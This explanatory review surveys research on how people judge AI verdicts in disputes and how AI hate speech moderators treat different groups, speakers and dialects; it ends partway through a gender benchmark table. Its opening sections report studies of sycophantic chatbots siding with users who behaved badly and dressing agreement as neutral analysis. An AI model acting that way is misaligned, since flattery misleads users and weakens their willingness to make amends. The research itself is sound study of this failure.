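*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) helps explain why this kind of bias is hard to see. The paper distinguishes sycophancy, which biases which information people receive, from making things up. In its experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. An unmodified GPT chatbot tended to supply examples that confirmed what people already believed. Of those who instead saw randomly chosen examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among people who worked with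 the chatbot.

A chatbot could do the same for the writer of the chat remark. It might point out that colleagues often complain about other shifts and that tone is hard to read in a text message. Both statements could be true, but if the chatbot never mentioned that the message called a whole nationality aggressive, the writer could easily mistake the answer for a balanced one because nothing in it was false.

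### How often AI sides with the user

Chatbots often side with their users, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested 11 models, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

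The forum's verdicts do not establish who was at fault, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts may reflect one population's norms. Their result held when they used other people's judgments as the baseline. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the models are no longer current. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which included the later GPT-5.2, found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time, but newer models may still flatter people.

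Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The conflicts included times when participants had excluded someone or made someone uncomfortable, which could easily describe a dispute over a remark. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to do the opposite. People who talked to the agreeing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also had more trust in the model's ability and integrity.

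After talking to the agreeing version of the AI, some participants called it "objective" or "fair", and one wrote that its advice was "free from bias" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Participants who had talked to the disagreeing version mentioned objectivity about as often.

Rathje and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both found that people could mistake an agreeing AI for an impartial one, but only Rathje and colleagues found that a disagreeing AI seemed biased. Their topics may explain the difference. A chatbot that argues against someone's view on abortion sounds like the other political side, while one that criticizes how someone treated a friend has no obvious side. The measures also differed. Cheng and colleagues counted what participants chose to write, so they would have missed anyone who thought the chatbot was biased but didn't write that.

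The wording of the replies may also hide the models' agreement with users, because a reader could mistake it for careful analysis. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* explains that the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic wording instead. When one user admitted pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years, a model called the behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

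People can recognize strong sycophancy when asked about it in a questionnaire, though. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than restrained ones by over two standard deviations, a very large difference. People may have less reason to question whether a chatbot is flattering them when it has just told them they handled a quarrel well.

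Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often read neutral replies as approval. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether agreement raised people's trust or disagreement lowered it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a design that can separate the two effects. It uses one AI that agrees, one that presents several perspectives without taking a side and, in some of the studies, one that challenges the user.

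People tend to read neutrality as approval, which could cause trouble for an AI mediator. If it spoke to each employee separately and avoided judging either, the writer and the Nigerian colleague might both leave thinking it agreed with them. Each would then have reason to feel betrayed by a compromise.

### When the decision falls on one's own group

An experiment on race shows that self-interest does not fully explain how people judge an algorithm. In *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2024) asked 604 people in the United States to think of a friend of another race who was otherwise similar to them. Participants then read nine stories in which they and the friend used the same automated system and one of them got a worse result. The worse result always went to the friend for half the participants and to the participant for the other half. In one story, a social media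 platform flagged one person's posts as objectionable more often than the other's, although both wrote about similar topics.

The table shows average ratings across the nine stories, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | White participants, friend loses | White participants, they lose | Participants of colour, friend loses | Participants of colour, they lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome is fair | 3.09 | 3.14 | 3.31 | 2.83 |
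| Trust in the system | 2.57 | 2.84 | 2.89 | 2.49 |
| The outcome is questionable | 5.37 | 4.69 | 4.89 | 5.36 |

Participants of colour trusted the system less, and questioned its results more, when it disadvantaged them than when it disadvantaged their friend. White participants trusted it more when it disadvantaged them, though their ratings of fairness hardly changed. The difference between the two groups in how much they questioned the outcome appeared in all nine stories, including the one about flagged posts.

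White participants also thought they were less likely to encounter such an outcome in real life when they lost (3.50) than when their friend did (4.32). They may have seen their own bad result as an oddity and their friend's as discrimination. If so, they were considering whether the result fitted a pattern they knew about, as well as whether it hurt them.

The same verdict could therefore damage an AI's reputation more with one employee than with another. If the AI cleared the remark about the late shift, the Nigerian colleague might see another case of a system failing people like them, while a white employee who lost a complaint might assume the AI had made a mistake. But the stories made unequal treatment obvious by showing two similar people side by side, and someone who receives a single verdict usually has no such comparison. Kim and colleagues also did not include a human decision-maker,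 so their results don't show whether people of colour would have trusted a person more.

### When a finding of prejudice fits one's politics

Liu and Moore (2022) studied cases closer to prejudice in *A Bayesian Multilevel Analysis of Belief Alignment Effect Predicting Human Moral Intuitions*. Their participants read about a reliable AI that had found a suspicious pattern in someone's decisions. In one story, a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage requests from same-sex couples. In another, a judge was unusually likely to rule against corporations in pollution cases. Liberals would tend to welcome the first finding and conservatives the second.

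The researchers ran the study twice, giving 202 people two stories each and 302 other people one story each. Participants rated on five-point scales whether the person should be investigated, whether they trusted the AI's judgment and whether the AI was fair. They were more willing to support an investigation when the finding suited their own political side, and this effect was much stronger among liberals than among conservatives. Liu and Moore had predicted the opposite, but their sample leaned left and may have included few committed conservatives.

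Politics had no clear effect on how much participants trusted the AI or how fair they thought it was. Participants could apparently accept that the AI had been fair and still not want to act on its findings. A manager with that attitude might call an AI judge impartial but ignore many of its findings, and a survey of trust would not detect this problem.

The results leave some doubt. In the second group, the effect on trust could plausibly have been as large as the effect on willingness to investigate. All participants were bystanders, and the AI detected statistical patterns in decisions instead of interpreting anyone's words. Calling a pattern unusual takes less moral judgment than calling a remark prejudiced, so participants had less reason to see the AI's finding as biased.

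### How the findings fit together

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. Choi and Chao's main result compares people an AI ruled against with people a manager ruled against. Rathje and colleagues compared people whose AI agreed with them to people whose AI disagreed. After ruling against someone, an AI can seem fairer than a manager would, yet less fair than if it had ruled in that person's favor. Choi and Chao's figures show both effects in the same experiments.

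In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked 801 people to imagine being the person at fault in a dispute taken from Reddit and to read a reply that either supported or criticized them. An AI wrote all the replies, but half the participants believed that a person had written theirs. Participants trusted supportive replies more than critical ones. They also trusted replies more when they thought a person had written them, and this gap was largest for moral trust, at about 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 7.

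This preference for a human adviser seems to contradict Choi and Chao. But the moral trust scale measures how considerate, genuine, well-meaning and truthful people find the adviser. People may want those qualities in an adviser but care more about impartiality in someone who rules on a dispute. The human in this experiment was also a stranger with no connection to the quarrel. A human resources manager may have a favourite, which gives a machine more of an advantage there.

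Participants who read a supportive reply thought they were more in the right, and it made no significant difference whether the reply was labeled as coming from an AI or a person. The effect was stronger among participants who saw the adviser as objective. A biased answer can therefore be more persuasive when its source seems neutral.

How the AI delivers its verdict probably matters too. Choi and Chao's participants read a short account of a decision, with no reasoning to dispute, while Rathje and colleagues' participants had a chatbot question their beliefs in conversation. Each objection in a conversation gives the listener something to call unfair, whereas someone who sees only the result has to imagine how the machine reached it. Choi and Chao warn that being unemotional may not help an AI that has to talk with the people involved, especially in mediation, which requires understanding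 their feelings.

Conversation can also change what the AI does. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored a user's political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. After a long interview with the writer, an AI judge might drift towards the writer's idea of what counts as prejudice. The writer probably wouldn't object, and the Nigerian colleague wouldn't have seen it happen.

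### Which comparison fits a charge of prejudice

For an employer choosing between an AI and a human resources manager, Choi and Chao's experiments are the best guide because they compare an AI with a person. They suggest that the losing employee would think the AI somewhat fairer. This advantage may not extend to mild penalties, and it could shrink once staff hear that AI can be biased. The finding also doesn't show whom people would choose before they know the result, which is the question Claudy and colleagues asked.

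After the ruling, the employer wants to know whether both employees still consider the AI neutral. The relevant comparison is between agreement and disagreement, because the AI has just told one employee they were right and the other they were wrong. The evidence suggests that their opinions of the AI will diverge even if it handled the case perfectly. Asking only the winner, or averaging the two opinions, would give a misleading picture of whether staff trust it.

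A charge of prejudice may widen this gap. The workplace stories were about credit for a project, a bonus and a car accident, and none required an employee to accept that they had demeaned someone. Cheng and colleagues' conversations about people's own misconduct come closer, but the chatbot in them had no power over anyone's job. No experiment in either group had an AI rule that a participant's own words were prejudiced, so we can only guess how large the AI's lead over a manager would be in such a case.

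Many employees will also have asked a chatbot about the dispute before any official ruling. If sycophantic chatbots had told both the writer and the Nigerian colleague that they were right, the company's AI would have to contradict one of those answers, and the employee who lost could cite that answer to challenge the ruling.

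## Whether AI protects all groups by the same standard

Two AI systems may disagree about the same sentence. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems the same sentences and compared the ratings. They also varied the group each sentence targeted, so their audit offers evidence on whether a single system treats insults to different groups alike.

They built about 1.34 million sentences. Each began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, and continued with a phrase such as "are a plague on society". Most of the hateful sentences also ended with an incitement, ranging from a vague warning to a call for extermination. The groups included races, religions, occupations and political camps, and some appeared under slurs as well as neutral names. Nearly 380,000 of the sentences were positive or neutral, to measure how often the systems flag harmless text.

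The systems tested were the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Google's Perspective API. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For the same insults aimed at "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.417 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 for Mistral's. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Lelkes says that technology companies now decide what people may say online "without any consistent standard".

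### What the scores can show

The systems score text on different scales, so we cannot conclude from their scores that OpenAI's service protected "woke people" less than half as well as Mistral's. Perspective scores how toxic a text is. The moderation services give a confidence score for whether a text contains prohibited speech, and the general models rated the text from 1 to 10 when prompted. The cut-offs for flagging text also differ. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that OpenAI's service flags text above about 0.40 and Mistral's above about 0.63.

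Comparing two groups within the same system avoids most of this problem. The table makes this comparison for six of the systems, and its last column is derived from the other two.

| System | Insults to "woke people" | Insults to Christians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
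| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Mistral moderation | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |

All six services gave higher scores to insults to Christians, but the gap between the groups was far larger for OpenAI's service than for the others. Its average score for insults to "woke people" was close to its cut-off, so it probably failed to flag many of those sentences. Mistral's service looks the most even-handed, but it scored nearly every hateful sentence close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference.

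Even a large difference within one system may reflect a standard rather than a bias. Many hate speech policies protect religion but not political opinions, though people dispute where that line should be. OpenAI's service may have been applying such a policy correctly. Such policies could also partly explain why insults about sexual orientation averaged 0.822 across the systems and insults about race 0.786, compared with 0.557 for ideology and 0.500 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. Vocabulary probably explains another part of the gap, since most of the list's terms for sexual orientation and race are slurs.

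Fasching and Lelkes gave the general models no definition of hate speech, to see what each would treat as hateful without one. When they reworded the request in ten ways, every model gave nearly the same verdicts, with agreement above 0.9 out of 1. Two chatbots that disagree about a remark may therefore be applying different but stable standards, and asking either one again would not settle the disagreement.

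Some differences can be described as simple rules. When a positive sentence contained a slur for Black people, as in "All [slur] are great people", Claude scored it between 0.855 and 0.998 and OpenAI's moderation service between 0.018 and 0.142. Claude apparently treated the slur as enough to make the sentence hateful, while OpenAI's service gave more weight to the friendly wording. Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored it 0.03. The researchers count Mistral's score as a false alarm, but someone could reasonably consider praise of the Klan hateful.

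### The same sentence about women and immigrants

An audit can distinguish bias from a difference in rules only if it compares groups that the same rule covers equally. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran a swap test of this kind, changing only the target of the speech, on four models from Chinese companies in September 2026. They selected 421 templates from HateCheck, a published collection of test sentences, that appear in identical form for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

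By the usual measure, all four models did very well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences they caught and the share of harmless ones they passed, was between 0.953 and 0.966. Wang and Song then calculated an excess error for each group. For a template *t* and a group *g*, let *e*<sub>tg</sub> be 1 if the model gets that version wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Over a set of templates *T*, the excess error is

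Δ<sub>g</sub> = (1/|*T*|) Σ<sub>t</sub> (*e*<sub>tg</sub> − ⅙ Σ<sub>h≠g</sub> *e*<sub>th</sub>).

The second term is the model's average error on the same template for the other six groups. A sentence that the model misses only when it is about women adds 1 to the women's total, while one that it misses for all seven groups adds nothing, because that sentence is hard regardless of the group.

On the 325 hateful templates, the excess error for women was 8.3 percentage points for Tencent's Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax M3.1 Flash showed no clear gap. Hy4 labeled "Women are just so sickening" as not hateful, but labeled the same sentence as hateful when any other tested group replaced women.

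The models also explained their verdicts. Hy4 missed the version about women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, it described the insult as personal or not aimed at a group, although it cited protected status when it caught the same sentence about another group. It described "I have so much disdain for these women" as strong personal dislike, but called the version about trans people hate speech. Wang and Song acknowledge that a model's explanation may not be what produced its verdict, but an employee would still receive that explanation as the reason.

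Changing one word can also change what a sentence means. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone in a quarrel, while "that trans person" draws attention to an identity. A human judge might therefore defend labelling a threat against "that trans person" as hate speech and the same threat against "that woman" as only a threat. This defence does not work for "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women as a group.

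When the prompt included HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gap for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. Chance could explain both changes. The definition omits immigration status, and Hy4 followed that omission closely. Its excess error for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its explanations for newly missed cases included the fact that immigrants were not on the list.

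Hy4 followed the written policy when it allowed insults to immigrants, but broke it when it allowed insults to women. An employer could fix the first problem by adding a line to the policy. That would not fix the second, because the policy already covers women, and the employer could discover that problem only by testing Hy4's verdicts.

The study also shows that comparing groups on different sentences can exaggerate bias. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% for any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical sentences, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points. Most of GLM's errors came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

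### Giving the judge a political persona

An operator can also shift a model's standard with an instruction that does not mention hate speech. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models each answer a 62-question political test as each of 200,000 personas, which are short descriptions of invented people. They then chose 400 personas with extreme results and had each model judge posts or memes as each of those personas.

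The personas barely changed overall accuracy on a general hate speech dataset. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B was right 78.0% of the time without a persona and 78.3% with one. A difference appeared when Civelli and colleagues tested the models on 688 Reddit posts that human raters had labelled as hateful towards political groups. The table shows how many of those posts a small and a large Llama model flagged.

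| Target of the post | Small model, left persona | Small model, right persona | Large model, left persona | Large model, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 55.5% | 68.0% |

The small model flagged more content of every kind when given a left-wing persona, while the large model flagged more of the hate aimed at its persona's own side. A mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba showed the same partisan pattern, so this effect may become stronger as models get better at playing a role, but two or three models are too few to establish a trend.

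In the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), Gianluca Demartini, who led the research, says it shows a risk that models will lean towards certain perspectives when they identify hateful comments. This is true of models told to play a political role, but the experiment does not show that models are partisan without one. Few employers would tell a moderation tool to act as an extremist. However, a milder instruction, such as to judge as a progressive human resources officer would, might have a similar but smaller effect, which the employer could miss by checking only overall accuracy.

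### Flagging harmless posts and missing hateful ones

A system can protect one group less well than others by allowing insults to that group or by taking down harmless posts by or about it. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found both errors in five commercial services: Perspective API and those from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They sent the services more than five million queries between March and August 2024.

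This is partly because the services relied heavily on single words. The researchers hid words one at a time or in combination to estimate how much each contributed to a score. Words such as "gay" and "jews" made harmless posts more likely to be judged hateful, and pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful posts pass. Such a system will tend to flag people who describe being gay or quote an insult to condemn it, and to miss contempt that names no group. In one test with 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385, so at least 185 of the flagged texts were harmless.

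Hartmann and colleagues also ran a swap test, replacing words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority. Words for LGBTQ+ people raised the score in every service, with "gay" raising it by an average of 0.24. Words for women and Black people had comparatively small effects, and words for Latino people often scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service was the least uneven.

Giving harmless sentences a higher score when they mention gay people works against gay people rather than protecting them, since they are probably more likely than others to mention being gay. Likewise, the extra sensitivity Microsoft reports for language against Black communities helps those communities only if its classifier can tell insults from complaints about insults.

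Language models have made similar mistakes even with a written definition. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets that people had labelled using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's widely adopted but controversial definition. The models sometimes flagged news reports, quotations, and typos that resembled a slur. The best F1 score was 0.66 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful posts that are flagged. Adding the definition's official examples made some models less accurate.

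### Implicit hate

People can express contempt without using a slur or even naming a group. For example, one text in the datasets Hartmann and colleagues used claims that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. The table compares the services' errors on Civil Comments, a set of mostly explicit comments, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which contains many implicit stereotypes.

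| Service | Explicit: harmless posts flagged | Explicit: hateful posts missed | Implicit: harmless posts flagged | Implicit: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed more of the implicit hate, and OpenAI's service and Perspective each missed over half of it. The comparison probably overstates the effect of implicitness, because the researchers used only Civil Comments on which all the human raters agreed, which would be easier to judge. The Civil Comments were also longer, which seems to have helped the services.

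*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) avoided much of this difficulty by keeping the hostile position the same and changing how the text expressed it. Its 4,745 subtle examples, covering 28 target groups, use reasonable-sounding arguments to blame or exclude people. Specialised detectors, general language models and safety models all did worse on these than on openly hateful versions.

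So in the group chat, a system that catches "The Nigerians on the late shift are all so aggressive" could still miss "I suppose that's how they raise them over there." The second remark might hurt the Nigerian colleague just as much, and its writer could more easily deny the prejudice. Groups that mostly face indirect remarks like this would get less protection, even though the rule is the same for everyone.

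Researchers have often left equal treatment of groups out of their evaluations. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarizes a review of 56 studies from 2017 to 2025. Only 35.7% of them fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, and only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate.

### Real posts in eight languages

The test collections also contain far more hate than ordinary conversation does. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and had trained native speakers label them. The main sample covered Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. On average, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful.

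At that rate, a classifier that looks good on a balanced test can be wrong about most of the tweets it flags. Suppose it catches 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 5% of the others (these rates are invented). Out of 100,000 tweets, 290 are hateful and it catches 261. It also flags about 4,990 that aren't hateful, so only about 5% of the tweets it flags are hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues found this kind of trade-off in practice. Even with the best specialised classifier for each language, they could not set a cut-off that gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages. GPT-5.1, a newer model than those audited by Fasching and Lelkes and by Hartmann, found most of the hate only by flagging a great deal that was not hateful. The systems did especially badly in the non-European languages. They did better in several other European languages than in English, even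 though English has the most resources.

The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding which ones were hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so human reviewers could find much of the hate by starting at the top. The researchers simulated this with the number of moderators Twitter had reported for six of the languages. In the simulation, the reviewers and classifiers together prevented 24.5% of users' exposure to hate on average. English, French and German users benefited noticeably, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated".

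Twitter had one hateful conduct policy for all these languages. An Arabic speaker would have had less protection under it than a German speaker because the Arabic classifiers were weaker and there were too few reviewers for the volume of posts. Greatly reducing exposure to hateful posts took about 1,000 moderators in German and at least ten times as many for a similar result in Arabic. A company with staff in several countries could have the same problem if it tested its AI judge only in English.

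### What newer systems do better

Many of the models in these audits are no longer current, and newer ones have improved unevenly. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2025 study of how well detectors recognize hate speech written by AI. The "safer" models are newer OpenAI models that no longer produced hate speech when asked, but a model's refusal to write hate speech does not show that it can judge other people's words.

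On the original study's texts, OpenAI's newer moderation model had the same F1 score as its predecessor, 0.838. One version of Detoxify, a free detector, improved from 0.730 to 0.811, but some of that gain may come from the cut-off, because Becker and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave each detector its best score. All the detectors did much worse on posts written by people, where OpenAI's newer model scored 0.520 and the best detector scored 0.663.

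The cut-offs also affected how the detectors classified texts about gay people. With the new cut-offs, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about them but wrongly flagged 508 that were not hateful, including one whose writer was glad to be gay. This problem did not appear with the original study's cut-offs. An operator who chooses the cut-offs with the best overall score could therefore make the system much harsher on one group without noticing.

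Before using GPT-5-mini, a newer general model, to label texts, the researchers checked it against human labels. Its overall F1 score was 0.865, about the same as that of the best specialised detector in the original study. It did much better on texts about Christians (0.959) than on texts about Asian people (0.754) or Black people (0.761). Each group had its own texts, so some may have been harder to judge, but the overall score does not show how large the gap was.

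In the most recent results, from Wang and Song, models were very accurate on simple sentences but worse at catching hate against women, a gap that researchers first reported in 2021 in an older kind of classifier. The study did not include models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may do better. The gap is avoidable, since MiniMax's model missed only two of the hateful sentences about women. But that model also wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it. It made this mistake about equally often for every group, so a swap test would not have caught it.

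## Whether the verdict changes with who is speaking or complaining

Most audits of hate speech detection change whom a sentence is about. An AI judge could pass all of them and still judge the same words differently depending on who wrote them, or the same conduct differently depending on who complained. Researchers look for this with swap tests that change the speaker or the parties to a dispute.

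### Dialect

Writers often reveal where they come from through their grammar and spelling, even when nobody sees their name. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that classifiers trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English (cited in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026). The classifiers had learned this from human labels. When the researchers told labellers the likely dialect of a tweet, they became significantly less likely to call it offensive.

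The problem has outlasted those datasets. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, and found that it scored text in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic, on average, than text in Standard American English. Ghimire worries more about the seemingly neutral cut-off that people apply to the score than about the score itself. In an invented example, a complaint scores 0.30 in Standard American English and 0.54 in African American English. With a cut-off of 0.5, the software flags only the second version, even though the employer has set the same cut-off for everyone.

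A higher cut-off for African American English would not be a simple remedy. Sabadin and colleagues point out that making a system less sensitive to a dialect also gives its speakers less protection, because the system will miss more of the abuse written in that dialect.

Language models can also describe people in unflattering terms based on their dialect but in flattering terms when their race is named. In a 2024 study covered in Gupta's *ChatGPT and other AI tools are full of hidden racial biases*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models more than 2,000 tweets in African American English, along with standard English versions, and had the models choose words to describe the writer. On a scale from −2 (least favourable) to +2, ChatGPT's words averaged 1.3 for Black people when the researchers named the race, but −1.2 for people who wrote in African American English.

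The researchers also gave three models an invented murder case and had them choose between life imprisonment and the death penalty after reading the defendant's tweets. The models chose death about 28% of the time when the tweets were in African American English and about 23% when they were in standard English. Training with human feedback had made what the models openly said about Black people more positive but had hardly changed how they responded to the dialect. An employer who asked a chatbot what it thinks of Black people would therefore learn little about how it treats a Black employee's complaint.

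More recent work extends the method to Nigerian English, which brings it closer to the colleague in the group chat. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, used 260 sentences, each in four varieties: standard American English, African American English, the formal English of educated Nigerians, and Nigerian Pidgin, an everyday language that many people dismiss as "broken English". Ten open models read each sentence as the words of a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each positive or negative adjective, the researchers calculated

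*q* = score(adjective | dialect) − score(adjective | standard American English),

where the score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the adjective, adjusted for its length. If *q* is positive for an unflattering adjective, the dialect has made the model more likely to apply it.

All ten models associated Nigerian Pidgin and African American English with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin did worst overall. Formal Nigerian English did better than standard American English when the models were screening tenants, but worse as the relationship became more personal. Since both Nigerian varieties indicate the same nationality, the models seem to react to a dialect's prestige as well as to where its speakers come from.

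Abdullah and Orji measured word probabilities, not verdicts, so their results don't show that an AI judge would reject a complaint in Pidgin that it would uphold in formal English. A language model also wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them. But the possibility is worth taking seriously when a dispute depends on whose account is more credible. Even one phrase might matter, because *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models tended to continue African American English in standard English, and that grammar such as the double negative in "ain't nobody" triggered this most strongly.

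People have the same bias. Abdullah and Orji cite a 2019 study in which official court transcribers misrecorded testimony in African American English often enough to distort the legal record. A manager who reads the Nigerian colleague's complaint may be no fairer to it than the software.

### How often a hate speech verdict flips

In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) had four language models classify 3,000 posts as hateful or not, then classify them again with the speaker marked as African American, British, Indian, Jamaican or Singaporean. In one version they added a phrase such as "The Indian person said", and in the other they rewrote the post in a dialect. The table shows how often the verdict changed for two of the five groups.

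| Model | African American, named | African American, dialect | British, named | British, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.3% | 8.5% | 1.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.7% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.3% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 12.6% |

The two more robust models, GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B, rarely changed their verdicts in response to a named ethnicity but changed about one in ten when the dialect changed. Microsoft replaces employees' names with pseudonyms, but this would leave dialect in place, which is the stronger cue, at least for models like these.

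A changed verdict can help or hurt the speaker. British dialect changed about as many verdicts as African American dialect, and many of the changes were from hateful to harmless. But when a post was originally judged harmless, the models were more likely to call its African American or Jamaican version hateful than its other versions. Two dialects can therefore have similar numbers of changed verdicts even though one group gets more leniency and the other gets more false accusations.

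Some flips may also have been correct. Llama-3-8B wrote the dialect versions, and it didn't always keep the meaning. It turned one writer's wish to shoot children into a suggestion that a "good ol' fashioned British bashing" would sort them out, which is a milder threat. Another 372 of its 15,000 rewrites were only refusals to produce offensive text. Both problems probably inflated the flip rates for dialect.

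The published version of the study (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) covers a slightly different set of models. Dialect again changed more verdicts than a named identity did, and larger models were again more stable. The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may change their verdicts less often.

### When the author has a nationality

An author's nationality can affect a model's judgment even when the text is in standard English. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contentious topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten descriptions of the author. The prompt either gave no author or attributed the text to a person, a person from China, France or the United States, or an AI.

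When no author was named, the models' agreement with the statements averaged over 90%, whichever model had written them. All four models agreed less when told the author was "a person from China". Across all topics the drop was modest. The largest was 6.2 percentage points, for the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24.4 points and that of xAI's Grok 2 by 14.2, while OpenAI's o3-mini fell by only 2.6.

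Some ratings fell to 0% when the author's nationality was specified. DeepSeek's model rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when that person came from China. The stated reason was that a Chinese author would be expected to accept China's claim to Taiwan. Grok 2's rating of a case for universal public healthcare dropped from 95% to 0% when the author was American, on the grounds that the proposal did not fit the American system.

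Germani and Spitale think the models treat people as sharing their government's position, then judge the statement from that position instead of on its merits. They do not think the models are hostile to Chinese people. They also suggest that developers may have trained the models to be cautious about official positions on sensitive subjects. Whatever the cause, an author who disagrees with their government gets a worse rating for not fitting a national stereotype.

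An AI judge of prejudiced language might make a similar mistake. If the person who complained about the late shift were also Nigerian, the judge might assume that a Nigerian could not be prejudiced against Nigerians and excuse the remark without considering its content. This is a guess, since the study measured agreement with opinions, not ratings of prejudice.

*AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's own account of the study, recommends asking a model the same question with and without the source. It also quotes Spitale as saying that language models should be "useful assistants, but never judges". The experiment better supports the narrower rule of withholding the author's identity from the model unless there is a reason to include it.

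### Men and women who behave badly

The judge of a dispute can react to the identities of at least two people. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which the writer has clearly behaved badly and asks a chatbot about it. In one, a writer who keeps bees with a partner spends the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else and tells the partner to trust the decision. Each scenario has a man's version and a woman's version.

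Ten models replied to both versions. An AI scorer then rated each reply's tone and recorded whether it put the full blame on the writer. The table shows how often four of the models put the full blame on the writer.

| Model | Intimate conflicts, men | Intimate conflicts, women | Public conflicts, men | Public conflicts, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 84.3% | 82.5% |
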